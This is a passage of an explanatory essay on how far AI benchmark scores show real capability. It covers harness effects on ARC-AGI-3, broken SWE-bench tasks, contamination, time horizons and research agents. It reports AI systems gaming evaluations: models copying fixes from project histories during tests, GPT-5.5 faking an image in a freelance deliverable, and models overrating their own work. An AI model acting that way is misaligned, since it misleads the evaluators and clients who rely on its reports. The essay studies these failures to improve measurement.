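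Comparison may help because models have no steady standard for judging a single answer. According to *V1* (2026), they also tend to overrate their own wrong answers. But comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 8 proofs make 28 pairs and 50 make 1,225. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also found that neither comparing proofs in pairs nor scoring them many times was consistently better. The result depended on the model and the problems.

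A long list of candidates is also harder to judge than a single pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested models as judges of research agents, which search for evidence and write up what they find. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound piece of work from a group with four to seven faulty ones. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because a judge that prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time would prefer it to all seven wrong answers only 48 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

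The most worrying result comes from *TMAS* (2026), in which a model repeatedly attempted 50 olympiad-level problems and scored its own solutions. It gave them an average score of 0.744 on problems it solved at least once, but 0.854 on problems it never solved. The model was more confident where it was always wrong, perhaps because it lacked the same knowledge when checking as when solving. The study is too small to show that every model does this, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's confidence as evidence that a hard proof is correct.

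Much the same can happen with facts. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that checking their own answers helped several small models on a set of school science questions. Self-checking was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth from its training data is likely to mark it as correct when it checks its answer.

Newer models are better at judging other models' proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 agreed with human graders on 90.8 per cent of proofs, while two human graders agreed with each other on 90.4 per cent. From the agreement between humans, the team estimates that each grader was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was therefore about as good as a person at grading these proofs, but most of the problems were at school level. First Proof's research problems are much harder to check.

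### Tests and proof checkers

A test suite runs each candidate program and compares its results with the right answers, which come from whoever wrote the tests. This works only when a computer can run what the system produces. If the tests leave out an awkward case, such as an empty list, a wrong program can pass.

Models can write tests too. Suppose a model writes a program to find the shortest route between many towns. It can also write a slow program that tries every route, run both on six towns, and check whether they agree. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) mostly avoids this approach because correct test inputs and reference programs are difficult to write, although its early experiments suggest that adding tests improves results. A model that has misunderstood the problem may also repeat the misunderstanding in both programs.

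A formal proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Its programmers supplied those rules, but they did not need to know anything about the theorem being proved. The case for crediting the system is therefore strongest when a checker selects among its proofs, because the checker contributes no ideas about how to prove the theorem.

Lean needs both the theorem and the proof in its language. If someone leaves out a condition when translating the theorem, Lean may correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Many proofs are also hard to write in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many university competition problems as the best formal system. GPT-6 Astra has settled several Erdős conjectures in Lean, so that gap has probably narrowed since 2025.

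### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Besides choosing among a model's outputs, software can control what the model keeps in memory, which changed Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and there are no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so remembering what happened matters a great deal. A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

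level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A system scores zero on any level it does not finish.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each action.

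The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue without the full text.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
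|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter because it could build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. None of the gap comes from output selection, since neither harness plays a game several times and keeps the best result, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run at each setting.

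Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from how the Adapter handled the conversation history. We can't confirm this from the published scores because they combine the two features.

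The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, but all twelve runs cost more than ARC Prize's policy limit of $10,000 per run.

### Which score is the right one?

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker intended it to use.

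OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test a few weeks before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

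OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. When the company preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the comparison is fair because it used the same model and games.

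Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that people make for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

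The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. Astra's score is then eight times Sol's instead of thirteen times, which is still a very large improvement.

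The headline comparison in July had a similar flaw. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC Prize's official test, so the scores are not directly comparable. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set of games is harder.

The Next Web also argues that "an assembled system" scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. OpenAI sells the memory features too, which weakens this distinction. For someone using a product with those features, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant.

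### What belongs to the system?

One rule that can help decide such cases is to count a general harness as part of the system if its makers fixed it in advance and ship it with the model, but to exclude a harness that people who know the tasks wrote for the test.

Under the rule, the 99.9 per cent result counts as Astra's own because OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in its products, any developer can turn them on, and they contain nothing about the games. A developer who leaves them off is using a different system, and 62.7 per cent is the better guide to how that system performs.

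The rule needs a small change so that it excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the tasks, whoever wrote them. Read literally, it would exclude the Standard harness because ARC Prize wrote that harness for the test and knows every game, even though the harness contains no information about how to win.

An extreme example is a "harness" that ARC Prize released to make this point. It scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. It clearly doesn't count, because all the knowledge in it came from people.

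ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of one game where it had scored zero without help. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. This second result shows why the rule would exclude the harness. Someone who saw only the first game would have greatly overestimated how well the model could play unfamiliar ones.

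Poetiq, an AI company, wrote a harness for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that makes the model improve its answers in a loop. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. It also worked with a Claude model, so it was not specific to Gemini. But Chollet and colleagues thought the harnesses of this type they had seen were domain-specific, so the gain belongs to Gemini and Poetiq's software together.

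Harnesses that the model can modify are harder to judge. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt while it plays. A model used an earlier version to play Pokémon games, starting without memories or hand-made tools. Whatever the model writes during a game is its own work and should count. The framework is general, but it doesn't come with the model and Karten finalised a version for ARC-AGI-3, so a report should name both the model and the harness. A good test would be to run the same version unchanged on an unrelated task.

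A harness can also be general without being part of the model. ProofCouncil's makers did not know the First Proof problems in advance, but their software does not come with Astra. The nine correct proofs in October therefore count toward ProofCouncil's score, and Astra's own score is seven.

The same rule applies when software does the choosing. Suppose the user's chat system came with a reliable proof checker and made 50 attempts before replying. It would find a correct proof 64 per cent of the time, and that rate would count as the system's own, although the model inside would still succeed on only 2 per cent of single attempts. If she had to install the checker and write the program that made the attempts, the rate would count as that of the combination she had built.

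What counts as part of the system will change over time. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from independent harnesses to be built into commercial products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. This is not a problem for the rule, since customers then get a more capable system.

A more serious difficulty is that a company could build a harness for a particular test into its product, where outsiders can't see it. The rule would exclude such a harness, but nobody outside the company could apply the rule. ARC Prize keeps its official games private, and it requires commercial systems to have monthly revenue of more than $10 million, on the theory that a product with many paying customers has to work on more than one benchmark. These precautions help, but they don't reveal what is inside the product.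 An outsider's best check is to give the system tasks that its makers could not have prepared for.

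## What does a benchmark score show about independent problem-solving?

A benchmark score shows how often a system passed a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs, and a manager concludes that it could fix most of her company's bugs alone. She is assuming that the fixes were marked correctly, that the system worked them out for itself, and that the bugs in the test resemble her company's. If she plans to replace a programmer, she is also assuming that the test compared the system fairly with people, that the system succeeds consistently, and that it can work without someone defining each problem and correcting its mistakes.

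There is now evidence against each of these assumptions for at least some well-known tests. Some of the faults make systems look better than they are, and others worse.

### Do the tests mark answers correctly?

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, became a standard measure of AI programming. It has 500 tasks taken from real problems in public Python projects, such as a function that misses one of the solutions to an equation. For each task, the system receives a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests.

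OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138, or 59.4 per cent.

Most of the faulty tests were too strict. In 49 tasks, they required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. In one of these, a programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

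The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because this audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. An auditor would most expect to find the opposite fault, a test so lax that a wrong fix passes, among those tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, while a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

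Some broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible, so systems can score above the limit of roughly 70 per cent that would apply if every broken task were impossible. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers cited lax tests more often than any other fault. A model can also pass an unfairly strict test if it has seen the original fix and so knows which details the test requires.

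Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted review had found errors in 42 per cent of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

These errors probably made models look worse. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and a model that makes a mistake will rarely arrive at the same wrong answer as the one in the key. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a technology consultancy, reports that all scores rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed mostly the same.

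Even with a correct answer key, FrontierMath grades only the final answer. An unsound argument that reaches the right number gets full marks, and a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank. FrontierMath is therefore a weaker test of whether a system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones than the October First Proof batch, which deducted marks for wrong proofs.

### Did the system solve the problems or remember them?

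A model's training data may include the test problems or very similar ones. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the problems come from public websites that developers also use for training.

OpenAI noticed memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task involved Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model used the setting because it had memorized the real programmers' later change.

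OpenAI looked for contamination elsewhere by having GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that exposed it. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential change in the original fix when given a few words of a task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code when given only a task's identification number.

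GPT-5 was given the answers, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases, then manually reviewed the examples it published. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how many passes depended on memory, because a model that has seen a fix might also have been able to work it out on its own.

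A system with access to tools can also look up an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the programming tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

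Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 percentage points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve them. Apparently, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers, but had looked them up because that was easier. The score of 73.0 may still be too high, because blocking the internet does not remove anything the model remembers from training.

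Contamination and faulty tests can partly cancel out. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 bug-fixing tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, a system that can fix 70 per cent of such bugs would score about 56. If it had also memorised the original fixes for 40 tasks, including 8 with faulty tests, it would pass all 40 and about 34 of the rest. Its score of 74 would be close to its true ability of 70 only because the 18 points gained from memorisation happened to offset the 14 lost to faulty tests.

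Developers can contaminate a benchmark without training on it directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that once a test becomes popular, people keep the methods that raise scores on it. Over time, these methods come to improve scores more than they improve the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some problems secret. A model that does much worse on those than on similar published problems has probably benefited from contamination.

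### Do the tasks measure the right ability?

A test with a flawless answer key and questions the system has never seen can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The "construct" is that ability, such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the exam is reasonable evidence of its ability to solve competition problems, but poor evidence of its ability to do mathematics with awkward numbers, which is harder for language models.

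With a team of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it is a better guide to common mistakes than to the newest tests.

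Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These checks matter most for small benchmarks. The hardest part of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on them. If we treat these as a random sample of similar problems, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a model that scored 82 per cent might be just as good.

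One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two requirements from psychology. Convergent validity requires that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires that these scores be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities than to one another.

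The simplest statistical model for this treats each score as a mixture of ability and error:

score of model i on benchmark j = λ_j × ability of model i + error

The number λ_j measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. If we put all the scores on a common scale, two mathematics tests with λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, provided their errors are unrelated.

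Discriminant validity is the harder requirement to meet with language models, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics tests, it may mostly show which models are newer.

Bean and colleagues cite work by Mary Phuong and her co-authors, who ran their tests many times and found that the highest scores came from outputs the model was unlikely to produce. The model could do the tasks, but would probably fail them on any one attempt.

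### Is the comparison with people fair?

People who report human scores also choose what to include. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the grid puzzles described above, the average test-taker scored 60 per cent, but at least two people solved each puzzle. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that people score 60 per cent or that people can solve all the puzzles.

The second claim gives people the benefit of many attempts. If ten people each had a 60 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, at least two would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. This is pass@k for people, with a different person making each attempt. It is useful for showing that a puzzle is solvable and therefore fair, but it is the wrong standard for comparing one system with one person. A system that scored 70 per cent would do better than the average test-taker but worse than the group as a whole.

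The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 covers only the people who completed a level, so players who gave up have no effect on it.

Suppose ten people try a level. Six finish it, in 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 actions, and four give up. The median of the six is 65. If we count the four who gave up as slower than the rest, the median of all ten is 85. A system that takes 85 actions is about as quick as the typical player, but it scores (65/85)², or 58 per cent, on the test.

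A system also scores zero on any level it does not finish, while a person who does not finish is left out of the comparison. Both choices favour people, which makes it more impressive that GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on nearly every level. But the players were members of the public playing these games for the first time, so the result does not show that Astra is more efficient than practised players.

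### How often does the system succeed?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its "50 per cent time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself works, which may be only minutes for a task that takes an expert eight hours.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR first has people do the tasks, most of which involve software, to find out how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. If t is the human time and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

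chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The number b measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80 per cent horizon as the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's estimates are at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. The second figure is so much shorter because the curve is shallow. The model fails some quite short tasks, so testers have to go a long way down the scale before it succeeds four times out of five. If we take 16 hours and 3 hours as exact, b is about 0.83, and the curve gives these horizons:

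| Chance of success | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are calculations from the curve, not METR's results. They depend heavily on the curve's shape, and a few faulty tasks could make a reliable model look unreliable. But they show why someone who needs a system to work unsupervised should not rely on the 50 per cent figure, since a system that gets half its jobs wrong would need constant checking.

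The curve averages over tasks, so it does not show how consistent a model is on any one of them. An employer therefore cannot tell from the horizon alone how much repeated attempts would help, or how likely the model is to succeed several times in a row (pass^k).

METR warns that it has too few long tasks to measure reliably above 16 hours. The Decoder quotes it as calling such measurements "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". METR says its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current best, but that the results aren't precise enough for detailed comparisons or extrapolation. It therefore reports Mythos's result as "at least 16 hours".

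### Can agents do research by themselves?

Most benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and a way to check the result. Research usually has neither, and researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an idea.

In 2025, the company Sakana AI used its AI Scientist-v2 system to generate whole papers, including the experiments. People chose three of them to submit to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, where the reviewers did not know who or what had written them. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The success rate of one in three applies only to the papers people picked, and the rate across all the papers the system wrote could be different.

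Peer review also depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that these experiments suggest a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, a team that submits three has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

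Kirgis and colleagues tried to remove both problems. They gave the central question of each of two papers, submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of new data differs from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

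They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the trial, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this expected an agent to get stuck on some technical problem.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Both began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other failed to build a detector, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, which the human expert called "a huge leap". Both stopped with more than half their money unspent.

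An AI reviewer that read the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the faults that human experts later criticised, including the agents' hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. This weakness differs from the one in the user's system with 50 proofs, because the agents had been told that their work was not good enough but did not find a way to improve it.

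The graders may have been biased. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Several members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The reviewer's criticisms make bias a less likely explanation for the rejections, but Kirgis and colleagues admit that the reviewer might have rejected any paper. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures.

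The human comparison also involves selection, because projects that go nowhere rarely become conference papers. The agents' papers were therefore compared with research that had worked out. Nobody tested what a human researcher could do with the same question in six days. Although nobody supplied ideas during the runs, people fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. That help may have improved the papers beyond what the agents would have produced alone.

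Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and stronger models have come out since. The study is more useful for suggesting what to look for. An agent may be able to run every experiment but unable to tell which ones are worth running, and benchmarks with a fixed goal do not test this.

A success rate can include many tasks that people helped with. In September 2026, OpenAI reported internal figures showing that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours. If, say, 60 per cent of such tasks had succeeded, fewer than 30 per cent would have succeeded without intervention. Some of the tasks in which people intervened might have succeeded anyway, but we can't tell how many from the success rate alone.

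### How much freelance work can AI complete?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that is closer to the manager's question about replacing someone. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

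When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, in the July 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent.

Part of the increase came from better software around the models. The testers added an AI critic that reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision, which they found especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because it costs more to run. No person chose or corrected anything, so the result is good evidence of independent work, but by the model and the critic together.

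The organisers started with 550 projects and kept only those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. People score 100 per cent by definition, because the standard is work that a professional has already finished. A second freelancer given the same brief might well fail to match the first, and giving some of the projects to new freelancers would show how often this happens.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, which it adjusted to agree with people about older models and then used on two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. Discovering this required opening the 3D model in the right program.

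The results also make METR's time horizons less useful to an employer. On the Remote Labor Index, AI systems were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled musician may do quickly. A time horizon measured mainly on software tasks does not apply to this mix of work.

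Freelance projects are still more clearly defined than most jobs. The organisers left out work that requires dealing directly with a client, and each project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two others that use realistic office work. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could do all of a profession's work from start to finish.

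Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, which include more of this untidiness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. The score is the share of a marking scheme that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks completed, so a chart could meet two-thirds of the requirements and still be unusable because it shows the wrong data.

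### Can a score be too low?

A poor score can also understate a system's ability. The answer key may be faulty, as some were in FrontierMath, or the prompt may be weak or the settings wrong. OpenAI's models did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept their earlier reasoning, and Kirgis and colleagues got worse papers from Opus 4.8 in trial runs with its reasoning switched off.

Some models also refuse to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the product sent about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, mostly because they involved science. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

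Both scores measure what a customer would get from Fable 5, which may be more useful to the manager than a measure of what it could do if it answered everything. For someone worried about dangerous abilities, both scores are weak evidence, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion.

Rising scores can still reflect real progress despite these faults. The corrections to FrontierMath changed the rankings little, and the unreliable AI judge on the Remote Labor Index still put the models in nearly the right order. A flawed test can therefore rank systems fairly well even if it is a poor measure of how much each one can do. Human judges also found that the share of freelance work the best agents completed acceptably had risen sixfold in less than a year, although better software accounts for some of the increase.

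People are also using the systems more for difficult work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25 per cent did so in August, though some of that rise may reflect greater openness about using AI. In August, 6 per cent of the preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which is hard to explain if mathematics scores improved only because the systems had memorised answers. But human authors chose the problems and decided which of the AI's arguments to keep.

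## How should a claim of capability be reported and checked?

When a preprint credits an AI system with a proof, readers usually can't tell how many other proofs the human authors discarded. Readers need seven pieces of information to judge the claim.

| What to state | What a reader can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts at each problem, and whether someone fixed it in advance | How often the system succeeds |
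| Who or what chose among the outputs, and with what expertise | Whether another user would have found the right one |
| All prompts and corrections | Which ideas came from people |
| Model version, settings and harness | Which system produced the result |
| Computing time and cost, including failed attempts | What it would cost to get another result like it |
| Failures, including blanks and crashes | How many bad outputs a user would have to deal with |
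| How many problems people tried, and how they picked them | Whether the successes are typical |

The mathematician Terence Tao described several of these gaps in a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his view that the evidence about AI in mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He complained that people announce successes but not failures, often leave out the costs, and don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the system. He also noted that part of a solution may already be in the literature, so a complete claim should describe the search for earlier work.

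Figures for the resources a system uses can mislead if they cover only its successes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most results in its October collection came from a common procedure, which averaged three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. The model reportedly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. If it also averaged three hours on the problems it failed to solve, it used about 32 hours of thinking for each one it solved.

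A system's score also depends on how the tester counts crashes. Suppose a system gets 60 out of 100 tasks right, gets 20 wrong and crashes on the other 20. It scores 60 per cent if the tester counts crashes as failures, but 75 per cent if the tester leaves them out. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular collections of code for training and testing AI agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. The definition of success can affect the score just as much. When they applied two definitions to the same saved outputs from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2 per cent under one and 13.3 per cent under the other.

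### Ten successes out of how many?

Suppose a company announces that its AI system has solved ten open problems. The success rate is 83 per cent if the company gave the system 12 problems and 1 per cent if it gave the system 1,000. The announcement and the ten proofs could be identical in both cases, but a mathematician with an open problem of her own would have much more reason to try the system in the first case.

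People can choose among attempts as well as among problems. If the company made 50 attempts at each of its 1,000 problems, the ten published proofs came from 50,000 outputs.

Google DeepMind gave a much fuller account when it ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many solutions passed each stage of checking.

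| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 | 100% |
| Its own checker passed the answer as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It addressed the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was new, for at least part of the problem | 4 | 0.6% |

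Fifty of the technically correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and many of these readings made it trivial. Of the 13 that addressed the intended problem, four rediscovered published solutions, five identified solutions already in the literature, and four were new. The experts thought none of the new results was enough for a research paper by itself.

Someone could truthfully report that 31.5 per cent of the answers the mathematicians marked were correct, or that Aletheia found something new on 0.6 per cent of the problems. The first figure helps a mathematician decide whether to read an answer from Aletheia, and the second helps her decide whether to give it an open problem.

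Feng and colleagues report their most impressive results less completely. They say that three of their research papers grew out of successes in a wider test, and that AI made no progress by itself on most of the test's problems, but they do not say how many problems there were.

Even when every result is counted, the success rate depends on which problems people picked. Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 remaining open problems for their apparent difficulty and interest, so a system that settles 3 per cent of their list might settle a larger share of all 652. They fixed the list in advance and reported a result for every problem, which prevents anyone from dropping the failures later.

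### What do existing standards cover?

Speaking to Scientific American, Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, asked how we can judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people are involved.

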